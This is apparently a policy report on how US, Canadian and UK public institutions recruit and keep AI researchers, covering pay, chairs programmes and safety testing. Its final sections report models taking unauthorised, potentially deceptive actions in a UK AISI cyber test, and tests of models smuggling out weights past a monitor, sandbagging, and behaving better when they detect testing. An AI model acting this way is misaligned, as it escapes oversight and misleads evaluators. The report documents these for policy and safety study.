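The Department of Energy wants to train 100,000 scientists and engineers in AI over the next decade. In January 2026 it asked universities, companies and other organisations how to do this, and received more than 270 responses. Department staff used AI tools to help summarise the responses in a July analysis, *Genesis Mission Request for Information (RFI)* (2026).

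One question was about what would attract undergraduates to degrees that combine AI with another science. The table gives a selection of the answers.

| What would attract students | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Hands-on research | 77% |
| Clear career prospects | 65% |
| Research that serves a public mission | 65% |
| Scholarships, paid internships or other financial help | 39% |
| Access to unusual facilities or data | 26% |
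| Flexible credentials, such as minors and certificates | 23% |
| Activities that raise awareness before college or early in it | 18% |
| Prestige | 13% |
| A guaranteed job, placement or interview | 7% |

These figures are less reliable than they look. One response could count under several headings, and it is unclear from the analysis whether the percentages refer to whole submissions or to individual points within them. Most respondents were institutions with programmes to propose. A university's opinion of what students want is useful, but weaker evidence than the choices students make when they have a job offer from OpenAI.

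Respondents also listed what the laboratories could offer besides money. Access to infrastructure made up 45% of the points raised, divided almost equally between data (15.2%), scientific instruments (14.3%) and high-performance computing (13.9%). Research experience and training came next at 13.8%, followed by mentoring and expertise at 9.7%. Respondents therefore mentioned computing no more often than data or instruments, which a laboratory has and a frontier company mostly lacks. Access to these may help recruit physicists who use AI, but it is less likely to sway researchers who study language models, because they have little use for instruments such as a neutron source.

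The department did not ask how to keep the AI researchers it already employs, but a few suggestions bear on the problem. The University of Maine proposed paying for students' education in return for a period of work at a laboratory, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign wanted temporary posts after graduation so that trained people would not leave. Several respondents, including Berkeley, favoured joint appointments or staff exchanges. Others said that the number of mentors, more than the number of classroom places, limits how many people the laboratories can train. If that is true, a laboratory that loses an experienced researcher to a company can also train fewer future recruits.

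### Who leaves

Figures on departures are sparse and cover all staff, not just researchers. Los Alamos director Thom Mason said the laboratory hired 2,500 people in 2023, its peak year, and that attrition had since returned to its historical rate. According to the American Institute of Physics, he expected normal turnover to be about 800 people a year. That is roughly one in twenty of the laboratory's workers, who number well over 15,000. The main complaint was the housing shortage.

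Sandia's director, James Peery, said in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024) that people were leaving the laboratory disproportionately between their third and seventh years. He blamed local schools, crime and health care for departures from the main site in Albuquerque. Losing staff at that stage hurts a weapons laboratory because new hires need years to become fully useful.

Neither director distinguished AI researchers from other staff, such as engineers, guards and accountants, or named anyone who had left for an AI company. Both spoke before the pay offers of 2025, and both run weapons laboratories, where much of the work has no commercial equivalent. Even with a low overall departure rate at Los Alamos, a small machine learning group there could have lost a large share of its staff. The laboratories could probably check this easily, since they already classify their jobs by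 field and grade (Argonne's AI post is a "Computer Science 2").

Job security, one of the advantages the Federation of American Scientists heard about, has also become less certain. In July 2025, Berkeley's director told staff in a video that job cuts were unavoidable, according to Marshall's *‘Unavoidable’ layoffs coming to DOE lab* (2025). The laboratory had about 3,800 full-time employees and planned to make the layoffs by October. Nextgov's *California lawmakers urge Trump admin to halt cuts to national labs* (2025) reports that some laboratories warned Congress they might have to dismiss thousands of scientists and technical staff. These warnings were about a proposed budget and don't show how many people eventually lost their jobs. Still, an AI researcher with a company offer would have had good reason to accept it that summer.

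### Testing models against classified knowledge

An AI company cannot properly test by itself whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Testers have to know which of the model's answers are correct, and US law classifies that information. Company staff generally have no clearance to see it. The laboratories have staff who know the answers and secure computers for running the tests.

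The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its experts red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to make it misbehave. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

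According to Anthropic, after a year of this work the partners built a classifier as a safeguard. This is a separate AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. NNSA first drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with people without clearances. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used examples from NNSA to write artificial test conversations, which let NNSA keep its secrets and protected users' privacy. NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled these conversations correctly, and Anthropic revised it.

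In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning conversations and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. If p is the proportion of concerning conversations, then

0.948p + (1 − p) = 0.962, so p ≈ 0.73.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 219 would have been concerning and 81 harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 81. Nearly all nuclear conversations in real use are harmless, so even a small error rate matters. At 3.6%, every 10,000 harmless conversations would produce 360 false alarms.

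Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic, and it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who were sending deliberately alarming requests and did not know it was running. This is decent early evidence that the safeguard works, but Anthropic gives no error rates for real conversations.

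The laboratories also have expertise in biology. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a study with OpenAI of the biological risks of frontier models. Erick LeBrun, a research scientist at Los Alamos, said at the time that the potential for misuse remained largely unexplored. The announcement only describes the plan for the evaluation, so it cannot show whether the model would have given anyone real help.

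### Safety as a by-product

The laboratories exist to produce science and protect national security, and the Genesis Mission has not changed that. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists 26 priorities, from fusion power to predicting water supplies. None of their titles is about AI safety. Several concern nuclear threats, but they propose AI as the solution. The executive order requires cybersecurity measures, the vetting of users, and a yearly report on scientific results, partnerships and student training, but it does not require tests of whether the models themselves are dangerous.

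The mission may create risks of its own. The Institute for Law & AI argues that combining AI, large datasets and automated laboratories makes it timely to modernise oversight of research that could be misused, especially in fields such as biotechnology. Some of the AI posts also focus directly on making AI more capable. Oak Ridge's senior scientist, for instance, will work on reinforcement learning for "self-improving models".

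Safety work is a by-product at the laboratories, but this matters less for nuclear weapons than for other dangers. The laboratories worked to stop the spread of weapons knowledge long before language models existed, so testing Claude for such knowledge is a natural extension of what their staff already do. A researcher who wants to study whether models deceive their users has a weaker case for funding. Argonne's post includes work on the alignment and reliability of models, which its holder can publish, but the purpose is to make the models more useful to scientists.

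Secrecy is harder to get around. Anthropic's account gives no scores from the year of red-teaming, so outsiders cannot tell how well Claude 3 Sonnet performed. There is good reason to withhold the results, since a list of the questions a model answered correctly would itself be dangerous. But this means the public learned about the work mainly from the company whose model was being tested. Anthropic did not pay the laboratory scientists, but they needed the government's permission to tell anyone what they had found.

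The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a paper from the frontier companies' industry body, suggests concentrating research on earlier steps towards a weapon, such as breaking into a nuclear site or stealing material. Researchers can study these without access to weapons designs, and laboratory staff could probably share more of the results. People with clearances would still have to study whether a model can help with the design itself.

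## The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs

Canada tries to keep AI researchers at its universities by adding to their pay and funding their students. The federal government created the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs in 2017 as part of a national AI strategy, which CIFAR describes as the world's first. CIFAR, a non-profit that started one of the country's earliest AI research programmes in 1983, runs the chairs for the government and was supporting 143 of them in May 2026.

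According to CIFAR, the programme aims to recruit leading AI researchers to Canada and to keep those who already work there. Because retention is an explicit aim, which it never was for the US National AI Research Resource, it is fair to judge the programme on whether researchers stay.

### How a chair works

Each chair is attached to one of three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or the Vector Institute in Toronto. The institute nominates a researcher, and CIFAR approves the choice and awards a renewable five-year grant. The researcher remains an employee of her university, which need not be near the institute. Jeff Clune, for example, teaches at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver but holds his chair through Vector in Toronto.

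ISED (2022), the federal innovation department, evaluated the programme's early years and listed four uses for the money: graduate students' pay and training, a supplement to the chairholder's salary, running costs such as travel and publication, and minor equipment. It also found that one institute spent 42% on graduate students, 40% on salary supplements and 18% on everything else between January 2019 and March 2021.

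Chairholders seem to value this flexibility. In a later ISED survey, 85% of them named the freedom to recruit researchers and students as a benefit of the programme, making it the most cited benefit. ISED did not report on extra pay as a benefit, so the survey can't be used to compare the importance of pay and recruitment.

### What a chair is worth

In *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, Davidson (2026) reports that C$24 million will pay for 42 new and renewed chairs. The terms are five years, to 2031, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*. If all the chairs are the same size, and 40% still goes on salary supplements, the sums are:

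C$24,000,000 ÷ 42 ≈ C$571,000 for each chair

C$571,000 ÷ 5 ≈ C$114,000 a year

C$114,000 × 0.40 ≈ C$46,000 a year in extra pay.

Both assumptions are shaky. The 40% figure comes from a single institute and is several years old, and a new appointment may well cost more than a renewal.

An extra C$46,000 would raise the pay of the median Canadian assistant professor of computer science by almost a third, from about C$141,000 to C$187,000. It would raise the median full professor's pay by 18%, to about C$298,000, or US$218,000 at the July 2025 exchange rate. That is still more than US$75,000 below the base salary in OpenAI's notice for early-career researchers. The supplement helps Canadian universities compete with other universities, but leaves their pay far below a frontier company's.

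The students' share would be about C$48,000 a year, enough for perhaps one or two doctoral students. About C$21,000 would remain for travel, publication and equipment, so a chairholder couldn't buy much computing power with her grant.

Chairs may have been worth more at the start. The first phase of the strategy set aside C$86.5 million for them, which comes to about C$824,000 for each of the 105 chairs in place by March 2021. This figure is rough because some of those chairs may also have drawn on later funds.

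The government has spent far more per professor in another programme. In August 2026, McGill University (2026) announced C$52 million of federal money over eight years for six researchers it had recruited from the US and Britain. That is about C$1.1 million a year for each researcher, more than nine times the average for a CIFAR chair. Most of the six work in fields such as RNA biology and engineering, where laboratories are expensive, which may explain part of the difference.

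CIFAR's list for May 2026 contains 22 new chairs and 20 renewals. BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent* reports 20 new chairs and 22 renewals. Amii has 32 of the 42, and Hemmadi reports that Amii has recently focused on recruiting people from outside computer science who can apply AI in their own fields. One of them, the biologist Russell Dinnage, came to the University of Alberta from Florida International University. Frontier companies probably compete less for biologists than for people who train language models, so appointments like this are a weak test of whether a chair can keep a researcher who has an offer from a company.

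### Evidence on retention

The programme had 105 active chairs in March 2021, 20 more than the target. ISED classed 55 as recruited and 50 as retained, based on how the chairholders entered the programme. A "retained" chairholder presumably already worked in Canada and may never have intended to leave. The total also does not measure how many people left later, because CIFAR can fill each vacancy with a new appointment.

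Two surveys asked chairholders which other posts they had considered. The second appears in ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025). The document is headed January 2025 but must be later, because it covers the period to 31 March 2025.

| Had considered a similar post | 2022 evaluation (52 chairs) | Later evaluation (72 chairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad only | 42% | 40% |
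| Both abroad and in Canada | 33% | 21% |
| In Canada only | 10% | 10% |
| Nowhere else | 15% | 19% |

The share who had considered going abroad was therefore 75% in the first survey and 61% in the second. ISED treats both results as evidence that the chairs attract and retain people. The results suggest that most chairholders had alternatives, or at least thought about them. But someone who considered a post in Zurich might have stayed in Toronto for her family, colleagues or students even without a chair. The surveys also provide little information about offers from companies such as OpenAI, because they asked about similar posts at other institutions.

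In its later survey, ISED also asked chairs what difference the money had made, and only 72 of 120 replied. Of those, 42% said their research would not have happened without the money, and about half said its scope, quality or timing would have suffered. That is a strong endorsement, but the respondents benefit from the grants and were answering the department that pays for them. Neither evaluation compares chairholders with similar professors who had no chair, so nobody can tell how many would have stayed anyway.

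Canada rose 20 places, to fourth, between 2015 and 2019 in an index of where LinkedIn members with AI skills were moving. But CIFAR did not name its first 29 chairs until 2018, so the programme could have contributed only to the last part of that rise.

The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, tracks where top AI researchers work. In 2019, 10% of the top 0.5% worked in Canada, a share second only to that of the US. By 2022 Canada's share had fallen to 3%, and it ranked sixth. Meanwhile, the number of chairs rose from 80 in the 2019–20 financial year to 121 in 2022–23.

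According to ISED, Canada continued to add AI researchers, but other countries added them faster. The elite group is also small by definition, so a few moves or a change in who qualifies can shift a country's share considerably. Canada might have lost more people without the chairs, so the fall does not prove that they failed. But it does show that a programme can meet its targets for posts while the country's share of the researchers it most wants to keep declines.

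Elissa Strome, who directs the national strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that some leading researchers still choose Canada over Silicon Valley's money because of the quality of life and the chance to join a strong network. Interviewees in the 2022 evaluation gave similar reasons, including flexible funding, the presence of pioneers such as Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, and Canada being a pleasant place to live. A government can't do much about most of these, but it can fund enough chairs to keep good researchers near one another.

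### The funding scare of 2025–26

In July 2025, CIFAR and the three institutes warned the government in a letter that they would be unable to recruit new chairs after 31 March 2026. The programme then had 126 chairs at 17 universities. The institutes wrote that some chairholders had already left for Elon Musk's company xAI, ETH Zurich and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Canadian Press obtained the letter through an access-to-information request, and FIPA, a Canadian freedom-of-information group, republished the news agency's report.

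These are the clearest losses on record, although the letter was a request for money and its writers had every reason to stress them. Two of the three destinations are universities, so Canada has to compete with well-funded academic posts abroad as well as company salaries. A supplement of C$46,000 is more likely to make a difference against a university's offer than against a company's.

The institutes asked for C$186 million over ten years for the chairs, as part of a C$434 million package that also covered start-ups and commercialisation. That is C$18.6 million a year, enough to pay for about 163 chairs at the average cost of a chair in May 2026. The autumn 2025 budget did not include the money. The delay mattered because academics usually start looking for a post nine to twelve months before they move, as the letter pointed out.

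CIFAR (2025) was still welcoming new and renewed chairs that December, and the May 2026 round used the last of the C$162.2 million the government had provided for 2021 to 2031. Strome said there was no gap, since every existing chair had funding until at least March 2027. She also admitted that the programme would have been in trouble if the government had not been talking about AI for the previous nine months. A chairholder whose term was about to end had to plan her next five years relying only on the government's talk about AI.

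On 4 June 2026, the government promised in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) to increase the programme from 130 chairs to nearly 200 and to speed up immigration for skilled AI workers. University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* gives the starting number as 143, which matches CIFAR's count after the May round. At May's average cost, 200 chairs would need about C$23 million a year. CIFAR had established six more chairs by mid-October, according to HEC Montréal's *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026), which brings the total to 149 if nobody has left since May.

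Neither evaluation counts departures, but the published totals allow a rough estimate. According to the strategy, the programme has funded more than 150 researchers since it began. Subtracting the 143 chairs of May 2026 leaves at least eight people who no longer hold one, and subtracting the strategy's own figure of 130 leaves more than twenty. Either way, most people who received a chair seem to have kept it.

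At least five of the departures came between July 2025 and May 2026. The number of chairs was 126 in July and would have been 121 in May without the 22 new appointments. If CIFAR appointed anyone else in between, more than five people left. Some of them may have retired or failed to win renewal. CIFAR pays the grants, so it must know who gave up a chair early and could easily publish where they went.

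### Waiting for computing power

The government promised chairholders computing power separately from their grants. The second phase of the strategy, which began in 2021, allotted C$40 million to the Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which coordinates academic supercomputing, was to set up three systems and give priority to chairholders and other AI researchers. ISED found that almost every step ran late.

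| Step | Planned completion | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring staff | October–December 2022 | 1 year |
| Inviting bids for the three systems | January–March 2023 | 1 to 1¼ years |
| Preparing the data centres | January–March 2023 | 1½ to 2 years |
| Choosing the systems | April–June 2023 | 1¾ years |
| Allocating computing time | April–June 2023 | 1½ years |

Procurement caused most of the trouble, because many organisations were involved in the decisions and equipment was scarce. The institutes wanted the new machines quickly, while the department and the alliance insisted on extra steps to ensure researchers across the country got a fair share. They then had to agree on how to divide the GPUs. The alliance spent nothing on the project in the 2022–23 financial year and C$1.2 million the year after, about 42% of what it had planned for the two years.

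An 18-month delay takes up nearly a third of a five-year chair. The delay also came just after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when large language models were increasing demand for GPUs. ISED does not link any departure to the delay, but its interviewees said that access to computing helps the institutes attract people.

Since then the government has committed C$2 billion to computing for researchers and companies. About half is for public infrastructure, including a large supercomputer and C$200 million for quicker improvements to existing systems. In its 2026 strategy, the government aims to have the supercomputer built by 2031, when the chairs awarded in May 2026 expire. Those chairholders will probably do most of their work on the improved existing systems.

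### Joint posts with companies

Interviewees told ISED in 2022 that the chance to hold a joint position with a company helped attract chairholders and keep them in Canada. A professor in such a position can earn company pay and use company computers while continuing to teach and supervise students at her university.

Three professors at the University of Alberta, Michael Bowling, Patrick Pilarski and Richard Sutton, led a DeepMind laboratory in Edmonton until the company closed it. They are still at the university, and CIFAR renewed all three chairs in May 2026. If they had given up their university posts to join DeepMind, Canada might well have lost some of its best-known AI researchers when the laboratory closed.

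Links with industry grew quickly in the programme's first years. Institute researchers wrote 16 papers with company authors in 2017–18 and 276 in 2020–21. Chairholders reported 880 peer-reviewed papers in 2020–21, which suggests that nearly a third of the institutes' papers that year had a company co-author, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same people. In the later survey, 48% of chairs had worked with the private sector and 19% said their research had led to a spin-off company.

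A professor who also works for an AI company is less independent, because she relies on it for part of her income and may need its permission to publish what she learns there. She may also hesitate to criticise its products. In return, she sees how the company works from the inside, which few outside critics can do, and her university still protects the research she does at the university. This seems a reasonable exchange for general research on AI, but it is a poor one for a researcher whose job is to check the company's safety claims.

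Jeff Clune, whose chair CIFAR renewed in May 2026, recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that is trying to develop self-improving AI. Its first investors valued it at US$4 billion. Judged by the number of chairs, this is a success, because a prominent researcher still has a Canadian university post. But he now has a large financial interest in a technology on which governments need disinterested advice.

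The government wants more such ventures and does not regard them as a failure of the programme. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the 2026 strategy includes C$130 million to help the institutes turn research into companies, and that some of the money will support founders building start-ups on research ideas. In their 2025 letter, the institutes complained that Ottawa did too little for researchers who leave the laboratory to start a business. The chairs programme exists to keep talent in Canada and has never required independence from industry.

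The institutes also get about half of their revenue from provinces, industry partners and fees. Google's charitable arm gave Amii $5 million for AI education, and Anthropic is offering Canadian universities and AI institutes credits for its Claude models (Nichols, 2026, *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*). Like the companies' gifts to the NAIRR, these contributions give the recipients a reason to stay on good terms with the donors, but a chairholder's federal grant does not depend on them.

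### Safety research

Chairholders choose their own subjects, so the programme supports safety research only when they want to do it. ISED's interviewees said that flexible five-year funding had let them move quickly into new areas, such as AI safety. A professor on an ordinary project grant would usually have to apply again before changing direction that much.

AI safety is still a small part of the chairs' work. Asked in the later survey how chairholders' research had been used, 53% of respondents mentioned indirect transfer of knowledge to commercial products, 27% policy or government programmes, and 9% security. The survey had no separate category for AI safety, so it is hard to know how many chairs work on it.

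David Duvenaud at the University of Toronto holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, which was renewed in May 2026. He spent an extended sabbatical at Anthropic, working on tests of whether models could sabotage human oversight, before returning to the university. He and others have since argued that people could lose control over their societies gradually, as AI takes over more economic and political work, without any sudden seizure of power. A company might be slow to fund such research, because it casts doubt on the ordinary, successful use of its products. Duvenaud's return shows that researchers can move to industry temporarily if their university keeps their post open.

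AJung Moon, who received one of the autumn 2026 chairs, works on robot safety. Aviation and car manufacturing have established ways of checking a whole system before anyone uses it, but robotics and AI still lack widely accepted ones. Moon's group adapts methods from safety engineering to fill this gap, according to McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*.

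CIFAR also runs a research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute relies heavily on researchers who work elsewhere. CIFAR funds projects academics propose, while the National Research Council, a federal agency, carries out work the government requests. Academics in CIFAR's programme keep their university jobs and can publish as usual, so the arrangement resembles a chair more than a civil service post.

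It is too early to say much about the programme's results. Davidson's announcement and CIFAR's *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026) both mention it, but neither names a grant or a finding. An older CIFAR scheme, the Catalyst grants, gives some idea of what small awards can do. It requires applicants to work with a chairholder and colleagues at other institutions. ISED describes one project that included auditing tools that could help hold AI systems to account, and another that used AI to detect gravitational waves. Recipients also reported new collaborations with researchers at other universities.

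The 2026 strategy commits C$50 million to expand the safety institute, so that it can track new risks, do more technical research and publish evaluations of AI models. Part of the money could fund international work on responsible AI. ISED found that this work had become essential but that the national strategy had not budgeted for it, so CIFAR and the institutes were paying for it out of other funds.

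### Yoshua Bengio and LawZero

Canada's largest recent commitment to safety research went to LawZero, a non-profit outside the chairs programme that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gave up the scientific leadership of Mila, which he had founded, and Hugo Larochelle now holds that post. LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. He hopes it could help scientists and also check AI agents by estimating whether their proposed actions would cause harm.

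*Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the federal government put C$150 million into LawZero and Germany added €100 million. Canada's contribution is three times what the new strategy gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and nearly as much as the C$162.2 million that CIFAR received for ten years of chairs. At May's average per chair, it would have paid for about 260 five-year chairs.

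There is a good case for concentrating the money. Building a new kind of AI model takes engineers and a lot of computing power, and a chair worth C$114,000 a year provides neither. A non-profit can also set salaries outside university pay scales. On the other hand, 260 professors would pursue many different ideas about safety, whereas LawZero depends largely on one. If Scientist AI proves much less capable than ordinary AI agents, companies will have little reason to adopt it.

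Bengio chose a non-profit structure to protect the work from commercial and political pressure. Public money makes LawZero less dependent on companies and private donors, but two governments now have a large stake in what it does. Both also want successful AI industries of their own, and LawZero's findings may sometimes conflict with that goal.

His move is hard to count as either keeping or losing a researcher. He stopped leading a public institute but did not join a company, and the institutes' July 2025 letter still named him among the chairs. Other chairholders may follow him to LawZero, which could offer them larger teams and better machines. If they gave up their chairs to do so, the programme would lose them, although they would still be doing publicly funded safety research in Montreal.

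## The UK AI Security Institute

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) work directly for the government, unlike Canadian chairholders, who work for universities. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its staff test advanced AI models, often before companies release them, and look for ways to make them safer. In mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, according to its *About* page. That funding is more than ten times what the NAIRR Operations Center receives each year.

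### How a ministry hired a hundred technical staff

The government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute at the international summit at Bletchley Park that November. Ministers wanted people inside government who understood the technology, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair, and the institute recruited research leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Their reputations probably helped the institute hire younger researchers, who could expect to learn from these leaders.

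Civil service rules made this kind of hiring awkward. Departments normally have to choose staff on merit after a fair and open competition, and the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this rule. The institute raised the problem with the Commission in 2024. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute wanted to hire some of the most sought-after people in their fields, who already had firm expectations of employers.

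The hiring process now looks much like a technology company's. Applicants for technical posts send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for these posts and sponsor their visas, but applicants for policy and operations jobs must still meet civil service nationality rules. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector.

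### A civil service salary plus an allowance

Base salary makes up about half of what the institute's most senior researchers earn. The rest is a "technical allowance", which staff receive with their salary and can spend as they like. The institute's research posts are also outside the pay framework that departments use for other digital and data specialists.

The table shows the AI Security Institute's salary scale in August 2026, taken from its *Expression of Interest*, a notice for researchers with ideas about controlling future AI agents. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary towards each employee's pension, and the last column shows the resulting amount.

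| Level | Total salary | Base | Allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

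Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The maximum was the same in late 2025, when the institute advertised a post called *Research Scientist – Strategic Awareness*, but the two parts were different:

£68,770 base + £76,230 allowance = £145,000

£68,770 × 0.2897 ≈ £19,900 a year in pension contributions.

If the whole £145,000 had counted as base salary, the pension contribution would have been about £42,000. The allowance therefore raises a researcher's current pay but doesn't increase her pension.

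The base for Level 7 has since gone up twice, to £71,525 by May 2026 and £74,605 by August. Each time, the institute cut the allowance by the same amount. A new recruit at the top level therefore gets the same cash pay as one hired in late 2025, plus about £1,700 a year more in pension contributions. The gap between institute and company pay has widened unless company pay has also stayed flat.

Few recruits can expect the maximum salary. In a May 2026 notice, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the institute advertised for researchers to study, among other things, how models behave when they detect that they are being tested. It expected to hire them at Level 4, or possibly Level 5 for exceptional candidates, so most would start on £85,000 to £95,000.

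Even £145,000 is about $196,000 at $1.35 to the pound, two-thirds of the base salary in OpenAI's early-career notice, though that job is in California and London salaries may be lower. UK AISI competes much better on pay with other British public employers. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, has advertised for a research engineer at £45,505 to £51,241, well below Level 3. A Level 7 researcher also earns nearly as much as the head of UK AISI, for whom its *Director AISI* notice offered £100,000 to £162,500 in June 2026.

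The budget could support higher pay. If the institute put 100 technical staff on Level 7, their salaries and pension contributions would cost

100 × (£145,000 + £21,600) ≈ £16.7 million,

or about a quarter of its annual funding, before payroll taxes. The ceiling probably has more to do with what the government thinks it can justify paying a civil servant.

### What else it offers, and what it asks

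The institute's biggest attraction for a safety researcher is access to unreleased models. According to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the end of 2025. Adam Beaumont, its director at the time, had previously been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency.

UK AISI researchers can also compare companies. Several developers let them read reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A researcher at OpenAI can read traces from OpenAI's models but would not normally see a rival's, and most academics see neither.

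The institute has priority access to computers in the UK's AI Research Resource and the national programme for a still larger supercomputer. It values these at more than £1.5 billion, but other researchers use them too, so the sum doesn't show how much computing power its own staff get. Staff can publish and work with outside researchers, and they have no product to ship. Some join on secondment, a temporary loan from another employer, which could let a professor try the work without resigning.

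Staff have unusually direct contact with policymakers. Geoffrey Irving, until recently the institute's chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that in his first few days officials asked him to check the technical details of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in 2024. A university researcher might spend years trying to influence a document like that. The institute's leaders can also write directly to the prime minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell did at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

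Security vetting can rule out good candidates. Every recruit needs a criminal record check and basic clearance, and some posts require more. The Strategic Awareness post required Security Clearance, for which applicants need at least two years of UK residence, and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting, the highest level, for which they usually need ten years. A researcher moving from San Francisco could get a visa but would not meet the residence requirement for that post. She would have a better chance with the August 2026 notice, in which the institute states only a strong preference for people eligible for a counter-terrorist check.

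### Who came, and who has left

Irving led research teams at OpenAI and then DeepMind before joining the government, as he recalls in *Why I joined AISI*. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal, both Oxford professors, became research directors. Other technical staff have come from Anthropic.

Many of these leaders have since left or changed jobs. Irving decided to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and start a non-profit, but planned to keep advising the institute. He called his job there his favourite so far. Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and a part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade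 Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Gal is also a former research director.

The institute has also changed directors. Ollie Ilott, an earlier director, now leads the government's AI Taskforce (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). Beaumont was interim director by mid-2026, and Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell now share the role.

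The founding team of Irving's non-profit, Resolution, includes Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from UK AISI's alignment team, and other members of that team have also joined. Resolution works on theories that might give people good reason to trust a very capable AI system before anyone trains it. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

Resolution also has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, although $52 million of it depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. The full grant is worth about £119 million, nearly twice UK AISI's annual budget. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution's founders promise pay well above non-profit and academic norms, though they will not match the equity that frontier companies offer. UK AISI therefore has to compete with philanthropists as well as companies for the same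 public-spirited researchers.

The founders considered joining a company but decided against it because they think companies' safety teams have converged on too few approaches. They also want to be free to raise the alarm if their research shows that alignment is harder than people hope. These are reasons to work independently of companies, but a researcher can do that without working for a government.

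The institute has been working to replace senior staff. In June 2026 it advertised for someone to lead its research in a notice titled *Chief Research Officer*, and in October it was inviting expressions of interest from potential research directors.

Turnover among the other researchers is harder to judge. DSIT's annual accounts (2026) cover the whole department, of which the institute is a small part, so named departures are the best public evidence. None of the people above left for a frontier company. That is encouraging, but they are a handful of leaders whose moves made news. A Level 4 engineer can join Anthropic without any announcement, and has more to gain financially than a well-known scientist who could have stayed at DeepMind.

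### Safety work

In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute made this public in August and described some of the behaviour as "novel and potentially deceptive", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). The incident reflects badly on the institute, which has to contain the models it tests just as it expects companies to, though it did disclose the failure.

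A test can also mislead less visibly. In 2025 the institute built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, according to its *Our Research Agenda*. In one, the model tries to smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, while doing a legitimate job, and a language model acting as judge tries to detect the theft.

A low score on such a task is reassuring only if it reflects the model's full ability. A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute has been experimenting with ways to detect this, according to Beaumont.

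Tests of how a model tends to behave have a similar weakness, because a model may behave better when it detects signs that it is being tested than it does in ordinary use. The AI Security Institute's model transparency team has identified freely downloadable models that game such tests. The team is looking for ways around the problem, including interpretability methods that could reveal misalignment that doesn't show in a model's behaviour.

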